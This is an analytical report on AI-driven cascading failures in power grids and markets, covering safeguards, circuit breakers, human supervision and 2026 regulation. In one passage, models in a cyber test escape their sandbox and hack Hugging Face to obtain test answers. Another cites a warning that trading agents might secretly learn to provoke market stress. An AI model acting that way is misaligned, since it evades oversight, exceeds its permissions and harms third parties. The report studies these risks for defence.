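In the false-headline experiment, the attacker supplied a false headline without breaking into any agent, and the agents' own orders caused the damage. By the counterfactual test used earlier, the agents account for nearly all of the fall, even though the event is an attack. Software that optimises for cost or profit can make a grid similarly vulnerable by removing spare capacity or making many devices act together. A small disturbance is then enough to cause damage, whether it comes from an attacker or an ordinary fault.

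When a weakness exposes the system to both accidents and attacks, an assessor should list it once in the fault tree and connect it to both causes. Otherwise the security and reliability teams may each judge the repair too expensive for their own budget, even if it would be worthwhile for the two together.

Some cases are harder to classify because the software itself produces the plan of attack. Danielsson describes a July 2026 test of cyber skills that OpenAI ran without its usual filters on high-risk activity. Two models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the test's answers. No person intended the break-in, so it was an accident by the definition used here, but Hugging Face's defenders faced the same problem as in a deliberate attack.

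A similar case could arise in trading. In *when the machine decides liability*, Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for financial regulation, quotes a Bank of England warning that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without their managers' knowledge. Such a model would time its actions as an attacker would, so an estimate that assumes accidents happen at random times would be too low. The Bank presents this only as a possibility, and the nearest experimental evidence comes from planning agents that Goldstein and colleagues trained, which learned to create artificial bubbles and slumps.

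Assessors should therefore check whether the source of the harm can choose when the harm occurs, regardless of anyone's intent. If it can, the "patient attacker" row of the expected-loss table applies, even when the source is a company's own software.

### Whether an accidental cascade could become a global catastrophe

Darius and colleagues state that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run grid could cause a blackout leading to a "complete halt of a functioning society". They offer this as an illustration, without arguing for it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues more carefully about catastrophe in general. He proposes that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make each other much worse, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His list of harms includes accidents, cyberattacks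 and disinformation. He claims only that the idea is plausible enough to explore.

For an accidental cascade in grids or markets to cause a global catastrophe by itself, four things would have to be true:

1. AI would have to cause larger accidents than the people and software it replaces.
2. One accident would have to affect many countries at about the same time.
3. Failures in electricity, finance and other services would have to make each other worse.
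4. The disruption would have to last until the damage was beyond repair.

**Larger accidents.** Bales describes two ways AI could increase the harm from accidents. It might make more mistakes than people but be cheap enough for firms to use anyway, or it might make fewer mistakes that each do more damage. For example, if human errors cut off 1,000 customers ten times a year and an AI error cuts off a million once every ten years, AI causes a hundredth as many accidents but ten times the harm. Shared models make the second pattern plausible, though no real blackout or crash has yet confirmed it.

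The main argument against a failure blacking out many countries at once is that grids are physically separate. North America alone has three large ones, and a loss of frequency in one does not bring down the others. When Spain and Portugal blacked out in 2025, the lines to their neighbours disconnected and the rest of Europe kept its power.

Software crosses those boundaries, though. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world in a few hours. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) uses that outage as a benchmark for its scenarios and puts the three largest cloud providers' combined share of the world market at about 64%. Nagaraj and Lee argue that dividing agents into separate groups can limit the spread of a fault between them, but that only preventing the fault or removing the shared dependence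 lowers the risk of a common failure.

This argument is convincing for office computers and perhaps for trading. It is much weaker for grids at present, because few operators let a shared AI model control equipment. Even CrowdStrike's update, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, left most grids and markets working.

An exchange can halt trading, and The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reported in 2026 that the Bank was considering whether it needs a way to stop trading across the whole market. But in Wang and Saxena's simulation, the US pause for individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline. Even when a halt starts, it leaves debts and margin calls in place.

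Finance also depends on electricity. Exchanges and banks have backup generators, but these need fuel, and their customers may have no power at all. If payment systems fail during a crisis, a central bank may be unable to get emergency loans to the banks that need them. Danielsson raises this danger for attacks, but it would apply equally to an accident. Power stations depend less immediately on finance, since they can run for a while without being paid. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists the spread of failures from energy to other sectors as an open research question. The Iberian blackout is some evidence against a rapid spiral of failures between power and finance, because it stopped much of daily life in two countries without causing a financial crisis.

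Grid operators have plans for a black start, or restarting power stations without electricity from outside. Huang and colleagues say this takes several days for a large grid, but Spain and Portugal restarted theirs in less than a day with help from their neighbours. If several grids failed together, they could not help each other and would take longer to restart.

Soltan and colleagues, as quoted by the security news site SecureWorld, argue that an attacker could cause a persistent blackout by repeating an attack on demand and disrupting the restart. An accident could also cause a persistent blackout if the faulty software still controlled large loads, but operators could usually disconnect the software once they knew it was the cause. The accident would be far worse if the cascade destroyed equipment, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace and manufacturers could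 not quickly replace hundreds. Protection systems usually prevent such damage, so a cascade leaves most of the grid without power but intact.

Each step also depends on the ones before it. If an assessor gave each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Estimating each chance separately and multiplying would be wrong, because the same shared supplier might cause the simultaneous failures and slow the recovery. There is no good basis for the 50% figure, and it looks much too high for the fourth step. The record supports the possibility of serious accidents that cross borders and last for days, but it contains nothing close to damage beyond repair. Evidence of a realistic way for one software fault to destroy large transformers in several grids at once would do most to change this assessment.

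## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Most safeguards interrupt only one of the ways a failure can spread. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, for example, checking headlines against a second source helped only when the trigger was a false report. An assessor therefore has to know which mechanism a safeguard is meant to interrupt and test it against that mechanism.

### Safeguards for grids

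| Safeguard | Mechanism it interrupts | Cost | Side effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-through requirement | Shared shut-off settings | New settings or sturdier power supplies | Electronics that stay connected during a long dip draw more current, which can lower the voltage further | Apply several voltage dips in a row and measure how much load disconnects |
| Ramp limit | Devices that switch together or follow one price | Batteries, or slower starts and stops | Slower help in an emergency | Add up the fastest change that all sites could make together |
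| Randomised delay | Devices that switch together | A short wait | False confidence if the devices all pick the same delay | Restart a large sample and log each start to the second |
| Hard limit on a learned controller | Lost safety margin, unfamiliar conditions | Less use of cheap power | Can block the one action that would help | Send dangerous commands, some with wrong or missing data |
| Fallback to a simple controller | Unfamiliar conditions | Two controllers to maintain | Many sites may fall back at the same moment | Turn off the learned controller at a busy hour |

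A ride-through test has to resemble the faults that make data centres disconnect. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued by the US standards body on 4 May, recommends testing new data centres at full load and, if possible, moving the voltage 10% up and down. That would not have exposed the problem in Virginia in 2024, when voltage fell by 60–75% and most of the lost load did not disconnect for good until the third dip. ERCOT's more demanding test for Texas (2026) simulates shallow and deep faults, high voltage and a gradual voltage change, and checks the simulation against real backup-power equipment. An assessor should also ask for a test with three or more dips within a minute. The NERC alert also recommends installing fault recorders at data centres, which matter because most sites will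 never have a full-scale test other than a real fault.

Ramp limits can stop the price feedback described earlier, in which a $10 error grew to $12 and then $14.40. If every device moves only halfway towards its preferred level in each interval, the price goes from $10 above normal to $6 below, 60 cents above and 6 cents below. After the first round, each new round multiplies the gap by:

1 − a(1 + b/s)

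Here, a is the fraction of the way that devices move, and b and s are the slopes of demand and supply (60 and 50 megawatts per dollar in the example). The swings die out if the result is between −1 and 1, so a must be below about 0.91 in this example.

Limiting how fast each site can increase its demand is not enough when many sites do so at once. Southern Company, a US utility, limits large customers to 20 megawatts a minute in normal operation, but 50 customers increasing demand at that rate together would add 1,000 megawatts a minute.

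Randomised delays are probably the cheapest safeguard. If the earlier fleet of 500,000 car chargers restarted at once after a power cut, it would draw 3,500 megawatts within seconds. Spreading the restarts evenly over half an hour gives:

3,500 MW ÷ 30 minutes ≈ 117 MW a minute

Spreading the restarts over half an hour means about 17,000 chargers start each minute and the average car waits 15 minutes. If each charger picks its own delay at random, the number starting in any one minute will usually be within about 1% of the average. But software that rounds delays down to a multiple of five minutes would start the chargers in six groups of about 580 megawatts each, and chargers that generate their random number from the same starting value would all restart together. The grid must still supply the full 3,500 megawatts by the end of the half-hour.

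A hard limit works as a filter between a learned controller and the equipment. The filter calculates the flows each proposed action would cause, then the flows after the loss of each line in turn, and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. In Malik's test, a filter that rejected dangerous actions kept a learned controller running about three times as long after a forced outage. But a filter with an out-of-date line rating will approve dangerous actions without warning. Filters also need a rule for emergencies in which every available action breaks some limit, because blocking them all means doing nothing.

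A simple fallback controller may be unable to protect the grid in the state that the learned controller leaves it in. Suppose a city imports power over three 100-megawatt lines, so losing one leaves 200 megawatts of capacity. A learned controller that can react to the loss within seconds might let the city import 225 megawatts. If the simple controller reacts too slowly to do that, it can safely run the lines only at 200, so it can't protect the grid if the learned controller fails at 225. The operator therefore has to keep the grid within the range that the fallback can handle, which gives up some of the savings that justified the learned controller.

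### Safeguards for markets

| Safeguard | Mechanism it interrupts | Cost | Side effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Software errors, selling without regard to price | A slight delay and some rejected good orders | Can stop a firm from reducing its risk | Feed in duplicated, oversized and badly priced orders |
| Firm-level kill switch | Software errors | Unfinished trades and lost business | The firm keeps whatever it holds, and the market loses a buyer | Hold timed drills with the staff who would be on duty |
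| Market-wide circuit breaker | Vanishing liquidity | Nobody can trade during the halt | Traders may rush to sell before it starts | Simulate crashes with traders who know the rule and traders who don't |
| Diversity of models | Correlated behaviour | More systems to buy and check | Some firms use a worse model | Give every model the same stressful scenarios and compare its orders |

Pre-trade limits usually apply to each order, but Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came from millions of orders that looked normal individually. A running total of orders sent would have revealed the problem, because Knight's router had only 212 customer orders to fill. For an AI agent, useful limits include caps on how much it can sell in a minute and how far the price can fall after it starts selling. A limit on the price fall would have slowed the mutual fund's selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash.

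The most important feature of a kill switch is speed. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a switch that took one minute to find and use would have saved most of the $460 million. The switch has to work from outside the agent, by cancelling its waiting orders and revoking its access to the exchange, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens to the remaining positions, because selling them all immediately could be as harmful as the original fault.

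Kill switches can make a crash worse if many firms' switches share the same trigger. If 20 market makers all withdraw when prices move 5%, the market loses all their bids at once, much as it did in the 2010 flash crash. Firms could avoid this by reducing their order sizes in stages or by setting different thresholds, but no firm knows the others' settings, and only an exchange or a regulator can check them.

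Diversity is the hardest safeguard to measure. Buying from more suppliers limits the damage from one supplier's mistake, but for the language models that Ross and colleagues tested, even an unlimited number of agents provided only about as much diversification as two independent ones. Using different data, goals and trading times may therefore help more than using different suppliers. For instance, giving each agent its own decision cycle made Wang and Saxena's larger crash shallower without changing the model.

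### Whether circuit breakers calm a market

China's experience is the best-known argument against circuit breakers. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds on the scheme's first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days, the index reached the second threshold only a few minutes after the first halt ended. The regulator suspended the scheme from 8 January.

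Investors who expected the market to close probably sold while they still could. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold. But the two days don't prove the effect, because investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

The design also made a rush to sell more tempting, because after a 5% fall, prices had to drop only another 2.1% to close the market for the day. The US scheme halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% and again at 13%, and closes the market at 20%. After the first US halt, prices have to fall another 6.5% to trigger the second. The US market reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second. An industry working group that reviewed those halts concluded that they had calmed the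 market without causing harm, although the exchanges that run the scheme took part in the review.

Research on the magnet effect is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, presents a theoretical model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and, when the market is near the threshold, makes it more likely to get there. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Cho, Russell and colleagues, studied Taiwan, where each share could move only a set percentage in a day. It found that prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. This is evidence that traders anticipate limits, but only weak evidence that they rush to sell.

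None of this research involved AI agents, which might rush more because software can continuously calculate the distance to a threshold and act on it at once. A modeller can test this by running the same crash with no halt, with a halt that the agents don't know about, and with one that they do. The difference between the last two runs is the magnet effect. A halt can also fail to start, as the simulated US pause for single shares did in every run with a false headline.

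The five-second pause in 2010, after which buyers returned, is still the strongest evidence for trading halts. A longer halt gives people time to check the news, but it also gives lenders time to send margin calls that force sales elsewhere. It therefore seems sensible to use short pauses first, and to set the thresholds far enough apart that traders don't see a second halt as inevitable after the first.

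### Supervision at machine speed

Requiring a person to approve each action fails when actions come faster than the person can check them. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, but someone who needed ten seconds to check each one could approve only 360 an hour. On the grid, NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes drops and oscillations in customers' demand that take only seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response.

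Slower work can overwhelm reviewers too. California's outage agents check about 500 requests every night, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need nearly 17 hours.

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave on 30 June as a Bank of England deputy governor, considered it unlikely to be realistic to rely on a person for every agent action. Supervisors can still do several useful things:

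- Set limits on size, speed and total exposure before the agent starts, and keep the agent from changing them.
- Approve the rare decisions that have lasting effects, such as a new objective, a new model version or access to another market.
- Watch totals across all agents, such as how many megawatts or shares they could move in the next minute.
- Stop the agents, and practise doing it.
- Review a random sample of actions afterwards, including ones that caused no alarm.

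Human reviewers need testing as much as software does. A grid operator could slip 20 outage requests with combinations known to be dangerous into a month's work. If staff catch only 12, they have missed 40%, and the operator shouldn't treat human review as a strong backup. A trading firm could run the same test with simulated orders.

### Grid rules in late 2026

North American rules concentrate on data centres as electricity customers. They don't directly regulate AI agents that control equipment.

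NERC's alert of 4 May was at its highest level. The seven actions it recommended were not mandatory, but grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August. NERC had already found that they mostly lacked adequate procedures for large customers. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC's report on an earlier, milder alert of September 2025 found that grid models could not predict how 25,504 of 33,282 megawatts of data-centre load, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*, a summary from a regional reliability body, adds that few recordings existed of how large customers behave during disturbances. The 77% is the share of load whose behaviour is unknown, so some of those sites may turn out to behave well.

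Binding rules are now on the way:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | FERC, the federal regulator, orders NERC to file its first standards by 31 December |
| 1 August 2026 | Ride-through rules take effect in Texas |
| October 2026 | NERC's proposed standards pass their final ballot |
| November 2026 | NERC and PJM send separate proposals to FERC |
| 16 January 2027 | PJM's proposed start date for its own ride-through rules |
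| 1 March 2027 | NERC's plan for further standards is due |

The order is FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports the November filings. In August, NERC (2026) also proposed to register the owners and operators of these sites so it could apply standards to them directly.

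NERC's first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements, and they may miss smaller sites. PJM expects NERC to address ride-through only in 2027, Utility Dive reported in August. The draft registration rules that NERC described in May covered sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or higher, but the standards in the October ballot start at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). A hundred 40-megawatt sites with the same protection setting would fall outside those standards, yet together they could drop 4,000 megawatts, slightly more than Virginia lost in July 2026.

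PJM's own proposal would fill the first gap in its region. In June, FERC noted that PJM's tariff had no ramp or ride-through requirements for large customers, as PJM (2026) acknowledged in September. Under the proposal that PJM (2026) filed in response on 16 November, new sites of 50 megawatts or more would have to show that they comply before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year. Ramp limits would come later. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such load and expects to add up to 30 by 2030, so most of the sites the rule would cover don't exist yet. PJM believes the rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. That is plausible, but the investigation has yet to establish which settings made the sites disconnect.

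Texas has gone furthest in requiring large sites to ride through faults. The first version of ERCOT's rule, from November 2025, covered sites of at least 75 megawatts where electronics make up at least half of demand, according to slides from NERC (2026). ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records the state's approval on 9 July and estimates that ERCOT will spend an extra $600,000–750,000 a year on staff. A site that fails to ride through a fault faces no immediate penalty. Utility Dive reports that it has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. It could therefore remain vulnerable for about a year after its first failure, although ERCOT can disconnect it if the risk is imminent.

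### Rules for AI agents

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and requires high-risk systems to have risk management, logs, human oversight and adequate robustness. Its recitals describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. An AI system that checks for overheating would probably count, but one that optimises dispatch may not, even though its mistakes could do more damage. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading agents. In finance, it covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

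These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers change them significantly.

Older rules, which apply whether or not the trading software learns, do more to protect markets. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have pre-trade limits and a kill switch. A US rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange.

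FERC published its first guidance on AI in energy trading on 19 November 2026. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), explains that companies remain responsible for trades that an AI system directed. FERC recommends that companies test AI strategies on past data, audit them and keep the prompts and instructions used in training. The guidance is about market manipulation, and its methods are less suited to cascades. Past prices don't react to an agent's orders, so a test on past data can't show whether the agent would deepen a crash.

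On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the largest economies, began consulting on sound practices for responsible AI adoption. Its recommendations have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

The Bank of England has started asking firms for basic controls on AI. In June, Breeden asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches to stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not announce a market-wide switch. The committee also judged that Britain's rules for critical suppliers would only partly address the risks from frontier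 AI. From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on, which should help regulators find shared weaknesses before they cause a failure.

### Whether new rules are worth their cost

The main objection to ride-through rules is their cost. Technology companies told regulators that compliance in Texas could cost billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Supporters of data centres also argued that redesigning the sites would take years, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*. These figures may be right, but they come from the companies that would pay, which is a reason to ask for a breakdown.

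Suppose complying with the rule costs $2 billion, or $100 million a year over 20 years, and a regional blackout costs $5 billion. Ignoring interest, the rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a blackout by roughly two percentage points. That is impossible on a grid that blacks out once in 100 years, where the annual chance is only 1%, but it could happen on a grid where 30 gigawatts of new, sensitive load would otherwise raise the chance well above 2%. If better settings alone fix most sites, compliance would cost much less and a much smaller reduction would justify it.

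Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed rapid adoption in Texas without more engineering work, and argued that the problem could be solved in several ways. The second point is a good reason to specify how a site must perform and let its owner choose the equipment. The coalition, an industry group, has also objected to rules that single out one industry. This objection has some merit, since a site full of electronically controlled motors caused several of the Texas events.

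ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) rejects two legal objections. Industrial customers and a cryptocurrency group questioned whether a grid operator may impose reliability rules on customers at all, and several companies called the rules retroactive.

The strongest argument for acting early is that problems become more expensive to fix later. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, gives the example of wind and solar plants, which the industry had to bring up to new requirements after they were built, at considerable cost. Germany's 50.2 hertz problem was one such case. Voluntary measures are also unlikely to be enough, because a data centre that switches to its own generators protects its computers but leaves most of the risk to everyone else on the grid.

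In finance, it is easier to argue that existing rules suffice. The US regulator found that Knight Capital had broken an existing rule on checking orders, so better enforcement would have done more than another rule. Knight was fined $12 million but lost more than $460 million. The risk of such a loss already gave it a strong financial reason to test its controls, and it still failed to do so. That suggests regulators should require evidence that controls work, such as the results of a kill-switch drill, instead of a written policy.

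Rules for individual firms don't deal with harm caused by many agents acting together, even if each one is sound. Few firms let agents trade on their own yet, and a detailed rule written now might not suit the agents they later use. Regulators could instead collect data on how much agents trade and run shared stress tests. Breeden warned that adoption could change quickly, so regulators should decide in advance what level of agent trading would justify market-wide limits.
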